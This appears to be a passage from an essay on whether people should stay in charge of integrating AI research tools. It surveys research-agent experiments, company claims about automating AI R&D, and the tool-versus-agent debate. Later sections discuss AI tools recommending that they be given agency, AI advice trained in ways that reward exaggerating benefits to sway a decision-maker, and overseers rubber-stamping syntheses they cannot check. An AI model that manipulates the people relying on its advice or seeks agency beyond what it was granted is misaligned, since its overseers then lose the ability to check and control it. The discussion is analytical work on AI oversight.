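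An AI reviewer had already made almost the same objection, that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't rule out others. But the reviewer listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing better experiments, and neither used even half of its $3,000. The agents had the relevant criticism but failed to integrate it, because they didn't select what mattered and change their conclusions to fit.

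AI reviewers might still be useful for judging when agents should start again, since the agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft. But both papers were bad, so we don't know whether those reviewers would have accepted a good one.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail. The authors also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same problems appeared, although this agent found real data. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its use for AI research.

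Agents may find it hard to change direction partly because of what they remember. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, compared 35 research agents and found that none kept a single record of how its idea had changed, what evidence had caused each change, and why. An agent with only the latest version of an idea can't easily tell which earlier decision to reconsider. Memory can't be the whole explanation for the rejected papers, because the agents that produced them could keep a research log and start new agents with no memory of the failed approach. They rarely started new agents this way.

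### Ideas that scored well until someone tried them

Even a person who checks a system's proposals may pick the wrong ones. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes a study in which researchers carried out 43 ideas about language models. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated 24 ideas, and human experts wrote the other 19. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project, and reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

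| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower averages, but with so few ideas, the final differences could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their early advantage than that they were worse.

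The researchers could change details such as the choice of data but not the central method. A fair comparison required this, but in a normal project someone who noticed a weakness in the method could try to fix it. The results are therefore better evidence of how well people can judge AI ideas in advance than of what people and AI could achieve by developing an idea together. Newer models may also produce better ideas, but judging ideas from text alone is probably still difficult. In 10 of 26 pairs in a 2026 test by Li and Chen, a judge who read only the text preferred an untested rewrite to the version researchers had carried out.

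### How much research AI companies say they have automated

OpenAI and Anthropic both published measures of their own automation in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company now has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of activity for every day worked by its research staff. This figure is an average, not a limit on how much agent work one person can direct, and the heaviest users ran far more than the typical researcher.

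OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents' work had succeeded and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take four to eight hours. The agents may not always have needed this help, because some might have recovered by themselves. OpenAI could test this by letting agents work without intervention on a random selection of low-risk tasks.

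High-level planning accounted for very little of the text the agents produced. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents seem to have taken over some coordination between colleagues. Fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams help them fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding these sessions.

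Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from below 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. It doesn't mean that Claude decides what the company should research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that AI at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

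To calculate these shares, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. Anthropic therefore relied on its own product to evaluate that product, and errors that the two models share could affect the result.

If AI made the 26% of work it leads infinitely productive and had no effect on the rest, total output would rise only about 1.35-fold (1 ÷ 0.74) in Jones's formula with the harmonic average and fixed budgets. AI's help with the work people still lead could therefore matter more than the work it leads.

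*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that evidence on automated AI research came almost entirely from what companies chose to release. Staff surveys are a particularly weak form of this evidence. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, criticized a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

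METR later got better access and, after an 11-week investigation, reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff used the models mainly as assistants and stayed in control, although METR saw signs that more of the work would soon be fully autonomous.

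Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If everyone had really become 12 times as productive while progress rose only about 1.9-fold, something else would have to be holding research back. But The Indian Express quotes METR as finding no evidence of "significant bottlenecks" to further progress. Employees may have overestimated their gains. The two estimates also cover different periods, since the 12-fold estimate is for the newest model and the 1.9-fold estimate is for a whole year.

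METR's estimate is uncertain too. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives METR's wider range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The index behind the estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The public report also lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, because Anthropic removed it to protect confidential information, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

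AI may be improving at research judgment as well. According to a gentic.news summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's best model in November 2025 chose a better next step in research sessions than the person did 51% of the time, and a newer model did so 64% of the time by April 2026. These are also Anthropic's own figures. Choosing the next step is a smaller decision than abandoning an approach after several days, which is where the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed.

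### Does adding a person improve the result?

A person working with an AI system can improve or worsen the results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combinations tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on those that involved creating something.

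The result also depended on whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. People who are better at a task may also be better at telling when to trust the AI. These experiments date from before mid-2023 and mostly involved short tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much an expert adds to a current research agent. But they do show that having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee a better one.

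Newer evidence suggests what people might contribute. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, compared 25 language models with 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. Both the models and the people predicted which features of academic papers go with discussing racial or gender inequality, and proposed theories to explain why. Li and colleagues scored the predictions against patterns that a machine-learning program had found in a large collection of papers, where 1 meant perfect agreement and 0 was what random guessing would give.

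| Prediction task | Average person | Average AI | All people combined | All AIs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features, racial inequality | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Single features, gender inequality | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pairs of features, racial inequality | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

The average AI did at least as well as the average person, and much better at judging how pairs of features would jointly predict discussion of racial inequality. Both did little better than chance on pairs for gender inequality. But combining predictions generally helped people more than AIs. For single features and racial inequality, the combined human prediction was significantly better than the combined AI prediction. The other two differences between the combined predictions could be due to chance.

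People gained more from averaging because their predictions varied more. Suppose the right answer is 10. If two people guess 6 and 14, each is wrong by 4, but their average is right. If two AI models both guess 12, each is closer than either person, but averaging their guesses doesn't help. Li and colleagues still found the human advantage on single features when they compared groups of equal size, so it didn't come only from having more people.

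Independent raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI theories, which were more elaborate, but the extra complexity wasn't associated with more accurate predictions. People were likewise impressed by something in the text of the AI research ideas that didn't lead to better results, so an integrator who chose a theory by how good it looked could easily have chosen the wrong one.

The AIs were also more likely to revise their theories when they saw the results. The agents in the rejected NeurIPS papers didn't respond well to criticism, but their task was harder. They had to recognize that their own experiments were poorly designed and find better ones, while the AIs here only had to rewrite a theory to fit results that someone else provided.

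The comparison is between people and AI, so it doesn't measure how well they would do together. A direct test could give some agents no research advice, others a few hours with an expert in the field, and a third group the same time with a scientist from another field. Graders would then compare the papers without knowing which group each came from. If only the experts helped, people would still need specialist knowledge to add anything as integrators. Lackenby's experience suggests that they do, as does the experiment at IG, where technology specialists often made the AI's drafts worse.

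The gains from combining predictions also suggest asking several people instead of one. A project could have five researchers predict which of an agent's proposed experiments will work before they see each other's answers or the agent's forecast. If they all read the agent's synthesis first, they might make the same mistakes as the agent, and averaging their answers would no longer help much.

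## Arguments for and against keeping people as integrators

Besides better results, safety is a reason to keep people involved in integration. As long as people combine what specialist tools produce, no single AI system needs both broad competence and goals of its own. AlphaFold can't make plans, so the most harm it can do by itself is to mislead a biologist. A system that understood every field in a project, chose its own next steps and controlled a laboratory could do far more damage if its goals were wrong. But if people can't keep up with their tools, companies and governments will have a strong incentive to build such a system anyway.

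In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who worked in philanthropy, suggested that advanced AI could be as harmless as Google Maps. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but a tool then shows the answer to a person, while an agent carries out the action.

### General capability from bounded services

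*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed this idea into a proposal called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document is a service, but making as much money as possible forever isn't. The collection of services can become comprehensive because one of them is the development of new services. Drexler writes that "the 'C' in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the 'G' in AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

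In cancer research, some AI services would develop techniques, run experiments or model biological systems, and others would manage projects and compare proposals. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, partly because the law requires it.

Drexler treats coordination as another service that machines could provide. People would choose among the resulting plans instead of doing most of the integration themselves: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." His proposal therefore supports keeping people in charge much more than keeping them as integrators.

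*Reframing Superintelligence* appeared before large language models became capable. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that it neglected foundation models, which developers train once on a wide range of data and then adapt to many tasks. Readers could expect a new model trained from scratch for every task in the economy. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) admits he had no idea how strong and general language models could become. He now expects generality to be a specialized role, in which a broad model coordinates narrower ones. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model coordinates 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

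The case for specialists is partly about the price of computing. Training cost is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers usually increase the two together:

training cost ∝ size × data ∝ size²

Training one model with 500 billion parameters takes about as much computing as training 100 models with 50 billion parameters each. This comparison leaves out the work of the experts who have to choose the data for each specialist model and evaluate the model. *Orchestrating Intelligence* warns that a coordinating model with minimal abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources. Dividing abilities among specialists therefore doesn't limit what the whole system can do.

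A later essay, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares the arrangement to the way institutions carry out large projects. Institutions have sent spacecraft to the Moon even though "no single person understands everything, and no unified agent controls the whole". In the arrangement Drexler describes, AI systems would compete to propose plans and criticize each other's, people would choose a plan, and specialized systems would carry out bounded parts of it.

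### Why agents might beat tools

Gwern thinks people won't settle for tools, and writes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". One reason is speed. Suppose a project takes 90 days of machine work and 10 days of human integration. Replacing the people with AI that works instantly would shorten the project by 10%. If the machine work becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, and replacing the people would then shorten it by 53%. Gwern therefore expects the incentive to remove people to grow as AI improves, even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

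Something like this happened in advanced chess, in which people play with computer help. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare openings. But chess has a fixed goal, and the result of a game is known quickly. Drug researchers may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, so an AI system has much less feedback to learn from.

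Gwern also argues that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself and improved from professional level to well beyond any person, because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool.

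These are good arguments for agency, but they provide little support for breadth. AlphaGo could only play Go. Gwern also cites YouTube, which replaced a program that predicted the next video with one that learned from the longer-term effects of its recommendations. One of the developers called this the largest improvement from a single launch in two years, but the new program still only recommended videos. Some of the evidence also relies on a loose definition of an agent. Gwern counts a neural network as acting when it focuses on part of an image, which a tool can do without affecting anything outside itself.

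An AI system used as a tool may also recommend that people let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks the most capable system they have for the best plan, that plan may be to let the system act. Developers also may not fully control whether they get a tool or an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that as AIs "are trained to be more effective, they tend to get more driven".

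### Keeping AI a tool

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) wants to close the "gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general-purpose. Keep The Future Human, the website for his essay, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. He is least worried about systems with only one of these properties, and thinks those with two need a lot of care.

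In "Engineering the future", a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that people could get almost everything they want from specialist AI tools. He writes that "to do better nuclear physics, we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", because there are already plenty of human ones. People would have to stay closely involved and make the key decisions. Any part of the system that acted by itself would need a guarantee, meaning an estimate of how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe that estimate. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, such as that a person can shut them down. Aguirre hopes that AI will make such proofs possible for much more complex software, which he calls very ambitious.

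Aguirre would also allow developers to combine tools into a general and highly capable system, as long as no component comes close to that on its own. This raises the same problem as Drexler's coordinating model. If people can inspect each component but can't follow how the components affect each other, they have little control over the whole system. In the title of a more recent essay, which Keep The Future Human advertises, Aguirre warns that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

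The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a different proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would be broad but would have no goals in the world. Its purpose is "to explain the world from observations". One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it in their research. It could also estimate how likely another AI system's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high. Bengio set up a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

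A system like this could read all of a drug project's specialist results and estimate the chance that a molecule is safe, but it would not order the molecule or start a trial. The difficulty is making it broad without letting it acquire goals. Gwern had thought the danger of a tool starting to behave like an agent was mostly theoretical. GPT-3 changed his mind, because it had learned only to predict text and could still imitate agents well.

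### Breadth, agency and authority

A drug project could give a machine breadth, agency or authority without giving it the other two. Breadth is competence across many fields, agency is the pursuit of goals, and authority is having the final say over decisions.

| Machine | Breadth | Agency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that answers questions about biology, chemistry and medicine | Yes | No | No |
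| A robot that chooses its own experiments to improve one chemical reaction, then reports to a chemist | No | Yes | No |
| A fixed rule that discards every molecule with a safety margin below one | No | No | Yes |

A robot may make small decisions, such as which temperature to try next, while the chemist decides whether to use the result. A rule that only compares two numbers can end work on a promising drug without anyone looking at it. Google's mathematics system had both breadth and agency when it worked on Marc Lackenby's problem, but Lackenby still decided what to do with the proof.

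Agency is easy to add to a broad model. A short program can prompt the model for the next action, carry it out, feed back the result and prompt it again. The model still only responds to prompts, but the two programs together are an agent. Drexler accepts that there is no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. Authority is easier to keep separate because it depends on an organization's rules. A company can require a person's signature before it buys any molecule, however capable its software is, but it can also drop that requirement if the signatures cause delays.

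### Does a human bottleneck mean that we need general AI?

General AI has to be broad, but it doesn't need goals of its own or any authority. Scientist AI, for example, would be general AI without either. So even if integration needs general AI, it doesn't necessarily need the kind of system that most worries Aguirre. The argument that integration needs general AI also has gaps, because a shortage of human integration might have other remedies.

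One way to keep people as integrators is for more of them to share the work, as they did on the Moon missions. The best objection is that the number of people can't grow as fast as the output of the tools. If output doubled every year and the number of integrators grew by 5%, each integrator would have about 630 times as many results to integrate after ten years. But people only have to integrate the results that bear on a decision. Andrea Pauli could ignore almost all of AlphaFold's 200 million structures because she was asking a question about fertilization. The number of people needed therefore depends on how many decisions there are and how many results each one rests on, and both could grow much more slowly than output. Sharing would still fail if one decision rested on more results than colleagues could explain to each other.

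Standard interfaces and narrow software can also take over some of the work. For example, *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) proposes a router that sends each query to the language model best suited to it. This automates the choice of model, but someone still has to reconcile answers that conflict.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replied more generally that the economy contains too many different tasks for anyone to write special-purpose software for all of them, and that some of the tasks would change before the programmers had finished. Software therefore needs to learn new tasks in any field by itself, which takes general intelligence. Drexler's answer is a service that develops new services as people need them. But a service that can build a tool for any field must know a lot about many fields, or be able to learn. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable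 Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, also favours specialists, but it proposes AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important. Both proposals still need something broad, but only the process that makes the specialists has to be broad.

A broad system that only answers questions could do much of the integration. It could compare the specialist results, point out conflicts and suggest which experiment would resolve them, and people could then decide whether to run it. Gwern would reply that a system able to run its own searches and tests will learn more. The Google mathematics system supports him, since its agents solved far more research problems than the model they were based on. But those agents worked on one question at a time and then stopped. Their results show that agency is useful within a bounded task, which Drexler's services allow, but an AI system with open-ended goals would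 need a stronger justification.

People could also accept slower progress. *Keep The Future Human* admits that under Aguirre's proposal "it will take longer to get immortality and the cure to all diseases" and calls this a real drawback. The slowdown would be enormous if Ajeya Cotra is right that a vast population of superhuman agents "will likely invent new technologies radically faster than humans could on our own". Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her view and calls for more thought about what it would take to build such technologies. If building and testing are the slow part, keeping people as integrators would slow progress less than Cotra's forecast suggests.

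### Competition between firms and countries

Even if everyone would prefer the slower pace, each firm might worry that its rivals won't keep to it. In the 19-day project, a firm that replaced its people would finish in nine days. The pressure would be much weaker in a drug project with 90 days of laboratory work that AI couldn't speed up, because replacing people would save only 10% of the total time. Regulators can also impose the same delay on everyone. For instance, no drug company can legally skip clinical trials to overtake its rivals. Gwern agrees that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

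Countries have no regulator above them. Drexler argues that speed matters most in tactical decisions, such as launching a defensive missile, and much less in strategy, where leaders have time to consider options. He expects leaders to keep authority over strategy because handing it to machines would bring growing risks for little benefit. That may be true of presidents and generals, but the pace of research depends on thousands of smaller decisions. A government could keep control of its strategy while its laboratories automated almost everything below that level.

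Aguirre replies that the winner of a race wouldn't control what it had built. *Keep The Future Human* says a race between the United States and China determines which nation superintelligence gets control of first. It suggests that the US government instead fund an Apollo-scale programme for secure and controllable AI. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that no country can be confident of winning, and that AI could create so much wealth that getting the largest share would matter less than avoiding a disaster. These are good reasons to cooperate if governments believe them, but a government that thinks it can win and control the result will find them much less persuasive. *Framework* accepts that cooperation won't happen automatically, and that countries will want ways to verify that others aren't preparing to attack.

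### Approving what you can't check

Competition can also leave people in their roles with less and less to do. Gwern sees signs that operational pressure is turning the people who oversee American military drones into rubber stamps.

Suppose an AI system gives the leader of a drug project a synthesis of the biology, chemistry and toxicology, and she approves it without being able to check it. The AI system is then the integrator, because it did the selecting, translating, checking and reconciling, and she kept only the authority to decide.

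An integrator's approval works as a check only if she is more likely to reject a wrong synthesis than a right one. If 20 out of 100 syntheses are wrong and she rejects 10% at random, she will reject about two wrong ones and eight right ones, so about 20% of those she approves will still be wrong. If she instead rejected half of the wrong ones and only 5% of the right ones, the error rate among those she approved would fall to about 12%. Her company could find out which case is closer to the truth by occasionally giving her a synthesis with a known mistake.

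The evidence suggests that people are poor judges of text that goes beyond their own knowledge. OpenAI used human ratings to train GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Gwern reports that raters easily fell for fluent but wrong answers. He also cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that an AI system's summary might leave out the drawback that matters most to people.

How developers train an AI system affects whether it has a reason to mislead the person using its advice. Drexler suggests scoring advice by how well it would work if she followed it, rather than by its actual results. Suppose a piece of honest advice is worth 10 if she follows it and 0 if she doesn't, and she follows it half the time. Exaggerating the benefits would raise that to 90%. If developers scored actual results, the exaggeration would raise the average score from 5 to 9, but under Drexler's method the score would be 10 either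 way.

| What the score measures | Honest advice | Exaggerated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Result if she follows the advice | 10 | 10 |

Training would reward exaggeration if the score were the average result, but not if it were the other score. Using the other score removes one reason to manipulate her, but it doesn't make the advice correct, and somebody still has to measure how well the advice worked. Drexler himself warns that competition may favour AI systems whose advice people like over those whose advice is good.

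Offering her several plans doesn't fully solve the problem either. Drexler imagines a leader under time pressure who scans "a menu of presumably excellent options" and chooses quickly. If every option rests on the same mistake about how much of the drug binds to proteins in the blood, choosing between them won't reveal it. Independent systems that criticize each other's plans might reveal the mistake, provided they don't share it.

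The project leader can still contribute in ways that don't depend on checking the science. She can decide which risks to patients are acceptable, or insist on another experiment before the company spends more. She can also be held responsible, which gives her a reason to ask how often the system has been right. A long record of correct syntheses would give her good reason to trust the machine, much as Hardwig's physicists trusted their colleagues. Protection against errors would then come from that record and from the experiments. Calling her the integrator would hide this, and might lead the company to spend less on tracking the system's accuracy and running experiments.

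### Facts and choices

Experiments could show whether people can keep up with specialist tools, and whether more people, better interfaces or a broad system without goals could reduce their workload. They could also show how much agency improves research, whether question-answering systems stay free of goals as they become more capable, and how often human reviewers catch a bad synthesis. The strength of competition is partly an empirical question, but firms and governments can change it by agreeing on rules.

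People can choose how much delay to accept and how much risk to take to avoid it. Suppose that keeping people as integrators held back medicine by five years, and that faster research would have saved 10 million people in each of those years. The delay would then lead to 50 million deaths. Replacing people with autonomous AI would lead to the same expected number of deaths if it carried about a 0.6% chance of killing all eight billion people alive.

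Researchers can try to estimate the delay and the chance of catastrophe, although their estimate of the chance would be very uncertain. Experiments can't settle whether a small chance of losing everyone is worse than the certain loss of 50 million people, or how much weight to give to people who would never be born. Keep The Future Human argues that we should wait because almost everyone will still get the benefits later. People who are already dying won't, and they might reasonably choose differently.
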